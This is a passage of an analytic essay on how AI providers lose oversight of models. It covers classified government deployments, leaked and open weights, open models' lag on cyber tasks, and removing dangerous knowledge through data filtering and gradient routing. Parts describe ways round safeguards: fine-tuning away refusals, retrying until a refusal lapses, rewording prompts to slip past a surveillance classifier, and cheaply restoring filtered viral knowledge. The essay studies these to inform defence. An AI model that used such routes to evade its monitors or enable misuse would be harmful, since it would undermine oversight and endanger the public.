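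Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the department was still moving classified work to other companies' models.

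A provider could do little on its own to remove a model from a network it can't reach. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public in one evening. Removing Claude from the classified networks took more than six months, even though the customer's own leaders wanted it gone. They chose that schedule partly because they wanted to keep using the model. A provider that wanted to cut off such a customer could stop supplying new versions, but the customer would decide when to turn off the old one.

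### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the department's new name, describes three conditions on how the models would run:

- The department would use the models only through a cloud. OpenAI would not put them on edge devices, meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone.
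- OpenAI would keep full control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that it runs and updates itself.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that the department stayed within three limits. Two are close to Anthropic's, and the third concerns important automated decisions, such as social credit scoring.

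The evidence for these conditions comes from OpenAI. The contract language it published covers how the department may use the models but not the cloud, the safeguards or the staff, which may well be covered in unpublished parts. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the department also wanted technical safeguards. It is unclear what the cleared staff can read, or whether they may tell uncleared colleagues about a violation.

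The published language permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read on its own, this clause would allow more if the department relaxed its policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text supports this fairly well for weapons testing, where it cites a directive dated January 2023, but less clearly for the human-control clause, which has no date.

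On March 2, OpenAI announced stronger wording that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying their personal data from companies. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models.

OpenAI argues that the cloud condition rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. The argument is good for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but weaker for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle take directions from a distant model. OpenAI would depend on its classifiers and staff to notice such use.

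### A limit that the provider cannot check

Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks a model to combine purchased phone-location records with names and addresses and list everyone who attended a series of protests in the United States. Both companies' terms appear to forbid this.

If the analyst uses Claude Gov, the model may refuse because of its training. If it complies, the monitor may give the prompt a high risk score, but only the government can see that score. Anthropic would probably learn of the request only from a whistleblower, a journalist or a court case. Anthropic could then end the contract, but the analyst would have had the list long before that.

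If the analyst uses OpenAI's model on the terms OpenAI describes, a classifier could block the request, and a cleared employee might see an alert. OpenAI could then tighten the classifier or threaten to end the contract. These safeguards depend on the classifier distinguishing forbidden surveillance from lawful intelligence work, which often involves the same kinds of data. An analyst could also remove the names of American places from the request to evade the classifier.

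Anthropic's wording was therefore stricter than OpenAI's, but OpenAI had better means of enforcement, if its account is right. Officials who follow contracts would still obey Anthropic's limits, and the department evidently thought them important enough to fight over. But Anthropic had no independent way to check whether the department was keeping its promise.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the relevant law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

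On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

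Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to push updates, and that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. The majority did not need that claim to reach its decision. The court also cited past refusals. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem.

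The court treated trained refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier, although they are one of the few safeguards that keep working once a provider has lost its link to a model. The department accepted OpenAI's safeguards, which also stop a model from doing certain tasks and which OpenAI says it can change at any time. That ability would give OpenAI more continuing control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, so the department's objection to Anthropic seems to have had more to do with who sets the limits than with technical control.

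In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now,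 the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

### Who decides and who checks

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the military fights. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that authority over military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company". A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it won't refuse mid-operation, and no one can fully predict what a large model will do.

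Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions. It argues that a supplier may still decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the department may then buy from someone else. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch suppliers. Anthropic also knows from its tests where Claude fails, and a general may not have that information.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The California court gave a narrower account of the negotiations, in which only the two contested uses remained. The department would have a stronger practical complaint if Michael is describing other terms, but the court based its account on emails and draft contracts from both sides.

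The government is right that a company shouldn't be able to overrule a lawful military decision, but the government agrees to a contract's limits when it signs. Checking whether it keeps to those limits takes away no authority that it hadn't already agreed to give up. If the government finds a limit unacceptable, it can refuse the contract, as it eventually did with Anthropic. Labelling the company a security risk goes much further, and is harder to justify when ordinary contract law would have let the department leave the contract.

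The government has a better objection to the company doing the checking itself, which is that OpenAI's employees would have to see something of secret operations, and each additional person with access could leak information. A company with a large defense contract also has a financial reason to overlook violations. Both problems are reasons to give the job to someone who works for neither the provider nor the office using the model.

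### Substitutes for the provider's supervision

Some oversight already takes place inside the boundary. Anthropic says the government tests each Claude model in several layers before approving it. This testing can reveal dangerous behaviour or unwanted refusals, but not what users will do with the model later. Claude Gov's risk scores cover actual use, though it is unclear whether anyone regularly reads them. OpenAI's cleared staff come closest to ordinary supervision by a provider. The department also told OpenAI that it planned a working group with AI developers and cloud companies. The group could discuss rules but would not inspect logs.

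An independent auditor could use the risk scores to choose which conversations to read. Suppose a network records a million conversations a month and 100 of them break an agreed limit. An auditor who read 500 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding one or more of the violations. If 80 of the 100 were among the 2,000 conversations the monitor scored highest, reading 50 of those 2,000 at random would raise the chance to about 87%. The auditor could report the number of violations to the provider without revealing what the conversations were about. The method fails if the monitor can't recognize the forbidden use, or if someone deletes records before the audit.

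The department's inspector general investigates it from within and reports to both Congress and the secretary. That office could employ auditors with security clearances to examine how the military uses these models. The published terms of the two companies' arrangements don't give it that task, and there is no public evidence that it or any other inspector has done such an audit.

An expiring license, like the short-lived keys that could stop a model in an AI Factory, would restore some of the provider's leverage. The provider would issue the next key only after receiving an auditor's report. Someone could carry the key and the latest classifiers into the building together, so the classifiers would not go years without an update. It isn't publicly known whether any of the deployments described here uses such keys. A military customer would have good reason to refuse an expiring license,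 since a late key could shut down a system during a war.

The provider could instead let the old model keep running and withhold only the next version until the customer passed an audit. This would be safer for the customer, and it would put pressure on customers that want the newest model. It would put much less pressure on a laboratory content with an older model, or on a department that can buy from a competitor.

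## Leaked and open weights on the user's own hardware

When a model runs on a classified network, the provider at least knows which customer has it, but once anyone can download the weights, nobody knows who has them. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and a few have lost control of weights they meant to share with a chosen group.

### Two leaks by people with access

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that fairly small models would let researchers without large computing facilities study the technology. Meta (2023) planned to grant access case by case to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, under a noncommercial licence.

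A week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link spread quickly, and CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding it to Meta's own code page. Meta did not deny the leak in a statement to Vice, and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Futurism's *Loose Lips* inferred that the leaker was probably someone with approved access, which seems likely, though Meta did not confirm it. Meta continued to share LLaMA with approved researchers. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had intensified the debate over open and closed AI research. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

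Meta had chosen researchers, but a good researcher may still be careless with a file or believe that everyone should have it. A leak also becomes more likely as more people receive the file. If each person with a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5% with 50 people and about 63% with 1,000.

The French company Mistral shared a model with a much shorter list of recipients, and it still leaked. In late January 2024, an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer, whom he described as over-enthusiastic, had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 for a few selected customers.

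A better check on the customer would probably not have helped here, because the customer was apparently honest and one of its employees was careless. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace the source of a leak. A watermark may deter the next employee, but everyone who had downloaded Miqu could keep it. By contrast, Anthropic could cancel the credentials of the outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview.

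### Why supervision ends

Once the weights are public, the developer can rely on little except trained refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, warns that further training can often remove these easily. That training takes far less computing than building the model did, and one person who has done it can share the altered copy with everyone else.

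Many users won't need an altered copy. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

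Yet Kimi K3 does well on standard refusal tests. Mistral measured how often open models refuse harmful cyber requests from three public test sets. Kimi K3 refused 94%, and Mistral's own Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6%, the highest of the group. If a model can score 94% and still help government testers write exploits, Mistral's figure is weak evidence of what its own model would do for a determined attacker. The figure also covers only the unaltered model. If each attempt has an independent 3.4% chance of success, a local user has about an even chance of getting an answer within 20 tries, and has no account that could be banned for trying.

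The police may find traces of misuse if they seize a local user's computer, but they need a suspect first, and no provider has records that could identify one.

A licence can still constrain companies that want to stay within the law. Mistral's licence for Large 4 lets people use and change the model and sell products containing it, but anyone who wants to resell access to it as a service needs the company's agreement (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). This gives Mistral some say over commercial hosts, which can monitor their own customers, but a criminal running the model privately can ignore the licence.

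### Who can run a trillion-parameter model

Mistral previewed Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It published them on October 29, after three more weeks of training. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as the largest LLaMA, so most people who download it can't run it.

The memory it needs depends on how many bits (binary digits) the computer uses to store each parameter:

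memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits each, the model's 1.05 trillion weights take up 525 GB (1.05 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 billion bytes). Four accelerators (chips built for AI work) with 141 GB of memory each have 564 GB in total, which leaves 39 GB for the conversation and intermediate results.

In practice, Mistral's official 4-bit version needs five accelerators of that size rather than four. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives its size as about 610 GB, or 4.6 bits per parameter. The format stores a scaling factor for every small group of parameters, which adds about half a bit to each, and the rest of the difference is probably parts of the model that Mistral kept at higher precision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that it also runs on four Nvidia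 B200 or B300 chips, which are newer and have more memory.

Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters to produce each token. It has 128 specialized sections, called experts, and at each step it uses four of them plus one that is always active. This cuts the computation by a factor of about 20 but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts. A computer could keep some experts on a disk and load them when needed, but it would run far more slowly.

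Volunteers and companies have published compressed versions that save memory by storing most parameters in 1 to 3 bits, with some loss of quality. The last column below comes from *Mistral Large 4* by Unsloth, which produces some of these versions.

| Version | Size of the weights | Total memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Just over 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB |
| 4-bit | About 610 GB (official version) | 630 GB |
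| 2-bit | 298–378 GB | 310–390 GB |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 256–270 GB |

Unsloth claims that its 1-bit version keeps 91% of the original model's accuracy at choosing the next token, and a 2-bit version 95%. These are the vendor's own figures, and small errors could add up over a long task such as an attack on a network.

A gaming computer, with 16 to 32 GB of memory and less on its graphics card, has far too little memory for any of these. But staff at Hugging Face ran a compressed version on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB, at about 15 tokens per second, or 1.3 million tokens a day. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack, which the Apple computer would need 77 days to write. The real time would be shorter, because much of the total is probably text that the model reads, which is faster than writing. Still, one desktop computer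 is slow for a long attack, though quite usable for writing a single exploit.

People with more money can buy a server or rent accelerators by the hour. The rental company may know who is paying but usually has no reason to look at what the customer runs. Companies, universities, governments, organized criminals and a few individuals with expensive desktops can therefore run Large 4.

Hardware was a barrier for LLaMA too. Stella Biderman, an AI researcher quoted in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, said that most people didn't own machines that could run its largest version. This barrier is getting lower because developers keep learning to fit the same ability into smaller models. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with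 the best models within about a year. If that pace continues, a person who can't run Large 4 today will probably be able to run something similar by late 2027.

### How far open models trail

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills by giving both the same tests and comparing the release dates of models that did equally well. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, at four levels of difficulty ranging from some technical background to expert. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the long simulations weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't always tell whether a model lacked hacking skill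 or just lost track of a long plan.

Epoch AI measured general ability instead, using an index that combines many public benchmarks. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is generous, since the open model has to score higher in only 5% of the simulated reruns Epoch uses to estimate chance variation. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

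| Measurement | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tests of models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

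The October figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. Epoch gives two reasons why its May estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the index can't include them. AISI's figure may be slightly too high, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models.

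All these lags are averages over fairly steady progress, and a sudden jump can take longer to match. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict when an open model will equal Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it has seen. In the joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this gap. If open developers train their models partly on closed models' answers, the open models will learn less about exploits when the closed models refuse to write them. Restricting cyber answers would then also slow the open models' progress, though this is speculative.

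A model several months behind the newest closed models can still be dangerous. In a report from October 29, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox. Because Firefox is open source, its developers publish the code of a fix before most users receive the update, and anyone can study that code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and a victim would have had to click only once. Epoch didn't need anyone's permission to use the model this way. Defenders can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update.

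### What restricting a closed model buys

In February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI started checking the identities of people who wanted fewer refusals on cybersecurity requests. By June, someone who had failed the check could download GLM-5.2 and get about the same skill on short tasks. The check therefore delayed a skilled attacker's access to that level of ability by about four months, and probably by longer for attacks with many steps.

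By the same reasoning, if open models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, between early August and early November. Even early November may be too soon, since Mythos was a jump in capability. On this estimate, how long defenders had before open models caught up depended heavily on when they got access. The first partners had the whole period. Organizations that joined in June had lost two months of it, and those that applied when the tiers opened in October had at most about a month left, although they got a newer version of Mythos with its own lead over open models.

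Defenders also need time to fix the flaws they find. If an organization waits two months for access and takes three months to repair its software, a six-month lag leaves one month to spare, but with a four-month lag attackers can exploit the flaws before the repairs are finished.

AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, these models can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as a model L months behind can. The ratio is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. An attacker with an open model is therefore at a real disadvantage against a defender who has access to the best closed one.

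That advantage is gone once a closed model is older than the lag. Strict filters on it still stop people who can't run a large open model or don't know where to find an altered one, and there may be many of them. But the filters do little against a professional criminal, so developers could reasonably loosen each model's cyber filters as open models catch up with it.

Stolen or leaked weights of a leading closed model would cut the lag to zero.

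### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out what a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Testing the model as released would have revealed little, because a malicious user could retrain it, so OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-funded attacker would. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised hacking puzzles that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text.

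Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, the closed model later run at Los Alamos. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, the second-highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, in both fields. The retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests, but it was not a substantial advance. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing the weights.

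This was a good and probably demanding test of an open model, since few attackers can train models as well as OpenAI can. But its conclusion quickly became outdated. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3 about 147, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores about 152. The index doesn't measure biology or hacking specifically, but nobody should assume that today's open models would also finish below o3 after malicious training.

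Another weakness of comparing new models with existing open ones is that many small increases in danger can each look acceptable but add up to a large one. Comparing new models with a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI also did, avoids this.

AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are the nearest later equivalent described here, but AISI didn't train the models to do harm, so its results are closer to a minimum than to a worst case. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral concedes the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. Those safeguards are mostly trained refusals, the kind of safeguard OpenAI's researchers removed first. A developer could instead try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model before publishing it.

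### The case for open weights

Many honest users want the same features that end supervision. A company that runs a model itself sends no data to a provider, so it needs no zero-data-retention contract and doesn't have to trust a provider to honour one. Tom's Hardware described one example, Northrop Grumman's disconnected servers. A company like that can supervise its own staff. Data centers like AWS's could offer some of the same privacy with closed models, but the customer would have to trust the hardware and the operator.

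Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but uses them in some of its own safety research. Structured access to closed models, as Bucknall and Trager proposed, could meet part of this need. But a researcher must persuade a company to grant it, and the company may change or withdraw the model during the study. With downloaded weights, another laboratory can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

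AISI estimated that tasks both models solved reliably cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Opus 4.6. Cheaper models help small organizations that can't afford the leading ones, but they help attackers on small budgets just as much.

For many governments, the strongest reason to run open weights on their own hardware is independence. A US order like the one that suspended Fable 5 in June couldn't switch off a model that a European hospital had already downloaded. Mistral sells Large 4 as a model trained from scratch in Europe that customers can own and control. But Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and customers also need American chips to run it. A government that restricted chip exports could therefore make expansion difficult, though it couldn't stop the copies already running. According to News.at, Chinese open models still score higher than Large 4 on a widely used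 general index, so a buyer who wants the best open model may choose a Chinese one. The developer can't read the buyer's data or turn the model off, but the buyer still has to check for flaws or biases that the developer may have left in it.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked its investigation of a break-in at the company. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, and he thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all.

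Papadatos is right about hospitals, because a new defence helps only the organizations that install it, and some will be slow to do so. But Hugging Face's experience shows that a capable open model is a useful reserve for defenders who haven't joined a program such as Daybreak in advance. It doesn't have to be the most capable model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, though it was months behind the best closed models.

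This suggests a compromise in which developers publish strong models but hold back the most dangerous abilities for a time. Mistral already does something like this. It publishes the weights of Large 4 and gives a specialized version to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The delay could give defenders enough time to fix the flaws the new model can find, but only if rival developers also waited. At least three Chinese companies publish models near Large 4's level, so Mistral could not delay the spread of these abilities much on its own.

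Governments have done little to set common terms. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open ones. The European Union exempts developers of freely licensed models from some duties, unless the models pose a systemic risk. It presumes that models trained with a very large amount of computing pose such a risk. News.at could not tell from Mistral's documents whether Large 4 falls into that category.

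## Removing dangerous capabilities from the copies users get

Fine-tuning can undo a trained refusal because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If the weights never contained that knowledge, the user would have to teach the model the subject. Nobody would need to monitor the use of such a copy for that kind of harm, and a leak would matter much less.

Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning, but the knowledge tends to return quickly. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model protected this way soon lost its protection after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company could therefore remove the protection by accident while adapting the model to its own documents. The paper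 also examines whether a developer could do better by keeping the model from learning the subject in the first place.

### Filtering the training data

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the data and the others after removing most documents on the biology most relevant to weapons. To filter the data, a program first compared each document with a list of technical terms and kept those containing fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those on dangerous subjects. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the list, about 8% of the main training set.

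The usual test, WMDP-Bio, can overstate what a model knows. It uses four-way multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote another version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss on subjects outside biology.

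The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. This is a large improvement, but the earlier safeguards were weak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. An attacker would also need the right text and some skill. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

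A filter also does little if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in each prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary. They argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a single fact, but a weaker one about a long project in which the model has to connect dozens of papers that the user can't follow.

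A company that hosts a filtered model could use this weakness to serve both tiers with one set of weights, by connecting the model to a library of the withheld documents only for trusted users.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring. With whole documents filtered out, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, while token filtering reduced it to the level of one trained with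 a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered model's scores on two medical exams fell to about chance, and its scores fell slightly in biology but not in unrelated subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions even after medical tokens are filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions more often. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse questions in one branch and answer them in another.

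### Restoring what a filter left out

Biological design tools are a harder test, because their developers have already released filtered models and the missing data are often public. The best-known case is the genome model Evo 2. Bloomfield and colleagues report that after Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on some of the human viruses left out of its training data, it became better at predicting sequences from others it had not been trained on. It also became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, a task related to the abilities that worry biosecurity researchers most.

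Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. To measure recovery directly, they trained versions of ESM-2, a protein model, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

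By the usual rule for estimating training compute, that is less than half a percent of the computing it took to train the model. Recovery costs more for larger models, and it took at least three times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. But even a tenfold increase would leave the price below $1,000.

The filter weakened predictions of the effects of mutations mostly for one virus family, the retroviruses, and hardly changed results for the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average could mislead readers about which viruses the filter covered.

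These results weaken the case for relying on filters in biology more than *Deep Ignorance* does. An attacker who wants to restore a language model's knowledge has to collect and prepare suitable text, but large collections of viral proteins are already available to download. Filtering would last longer if access to the data that restore an ability were restricted, which is part of the argument for Biosecurity Data Levels. When the data are already in circulation, filtering mainly stops people who can run a model but not train one.

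### Access by content category

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model removes it for every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes dividing sensitive knowledge into categories and giving each user access to some of them. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, anyone may ask about basic knowledge, but users must verify their identity to ask about gene-editing protocols and need a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins.

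Experts would draw up the categories by breaking a dangerous project into its parts and estimating how often each part is used for harmless work. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The system would refuse questions in a restricted category unless the user had the right credential. This would make it harder to split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, because the user would need a credential for the pieces too.

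Wybitul expects little expense or disruption. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That average has the same weakness as Anthropic's early figure for blocked Fable 5 sessions, since nearly all the inconvenience would fall on biologists. Wybitul also acknowledges that some harmful projects may not break down neatly, that linking names to questions could enable surveillance, and that some countries don't issue the necessary certificates.

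The provider has to recognize which category an answer belongs to. It could use classifiers or train separate models. Wybitul considers separate models the most robust choice, but impractical if the provider needs dozens. He instead suggests a single model with expert modules, small parts of the network that each hold one kind of knowledge. If someone asks about virology, the virology module activates. A separate program detects this, checks whether the user has permission, and stops the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module inactive would escape detection but lose access to the knowledge.

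Wybitul calls this design "entirely theoretical". It also works only if the provider controls the machine, because someone with a local copy could delete the program that checks permission. A developer that wanted to hand out the weights would have to remove the module first, which requires a way to put the knowledge in one place during training.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, had already shown how this might work. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The computer then works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. This is the parameter's gradient, g, and the training program uses it to change the parameter w so that the loss falls:

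change in w = −η × g

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Gradient routing adds a mask, α, which depends on what the text is about:

change in w = −η × α × g

If α is 1, training on the text updates the parameter as usual, and if α is 0, it leaves the parameter unchanged. Cloud and colleagues use the same principle but apply the masks as the gradients pass back through the network, which is more complicated.

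A toy model has one core parameter, c, and one module parameter, m. Both start at 0, the model's output is c + m, and the right answer to a virology question is 10.

1. In ordinary training, c and m have the same gradient, so they grow together until each reaches 5.
2. If the developer now deletes the module, the core still outputs 5. Half of the answer has survived.
3. With gradient routing, the mask for virology is 0 for c and 1 for m. Only m changes, and it grows to 10.
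4. Deleting the module now returns the output to 0, because the core never learned anything about virology.

Real models are less tidy, but Cloud and colleagues got a similar separation in a small network. The network compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws the pictures from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

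They then tried to remove virology knowledge from a language model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 common words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small region and deleted it after training. The deletion damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little fine-tuning on general text. They also retrained it on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text. The difference remained when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the region had learned more about virology than those words alone.

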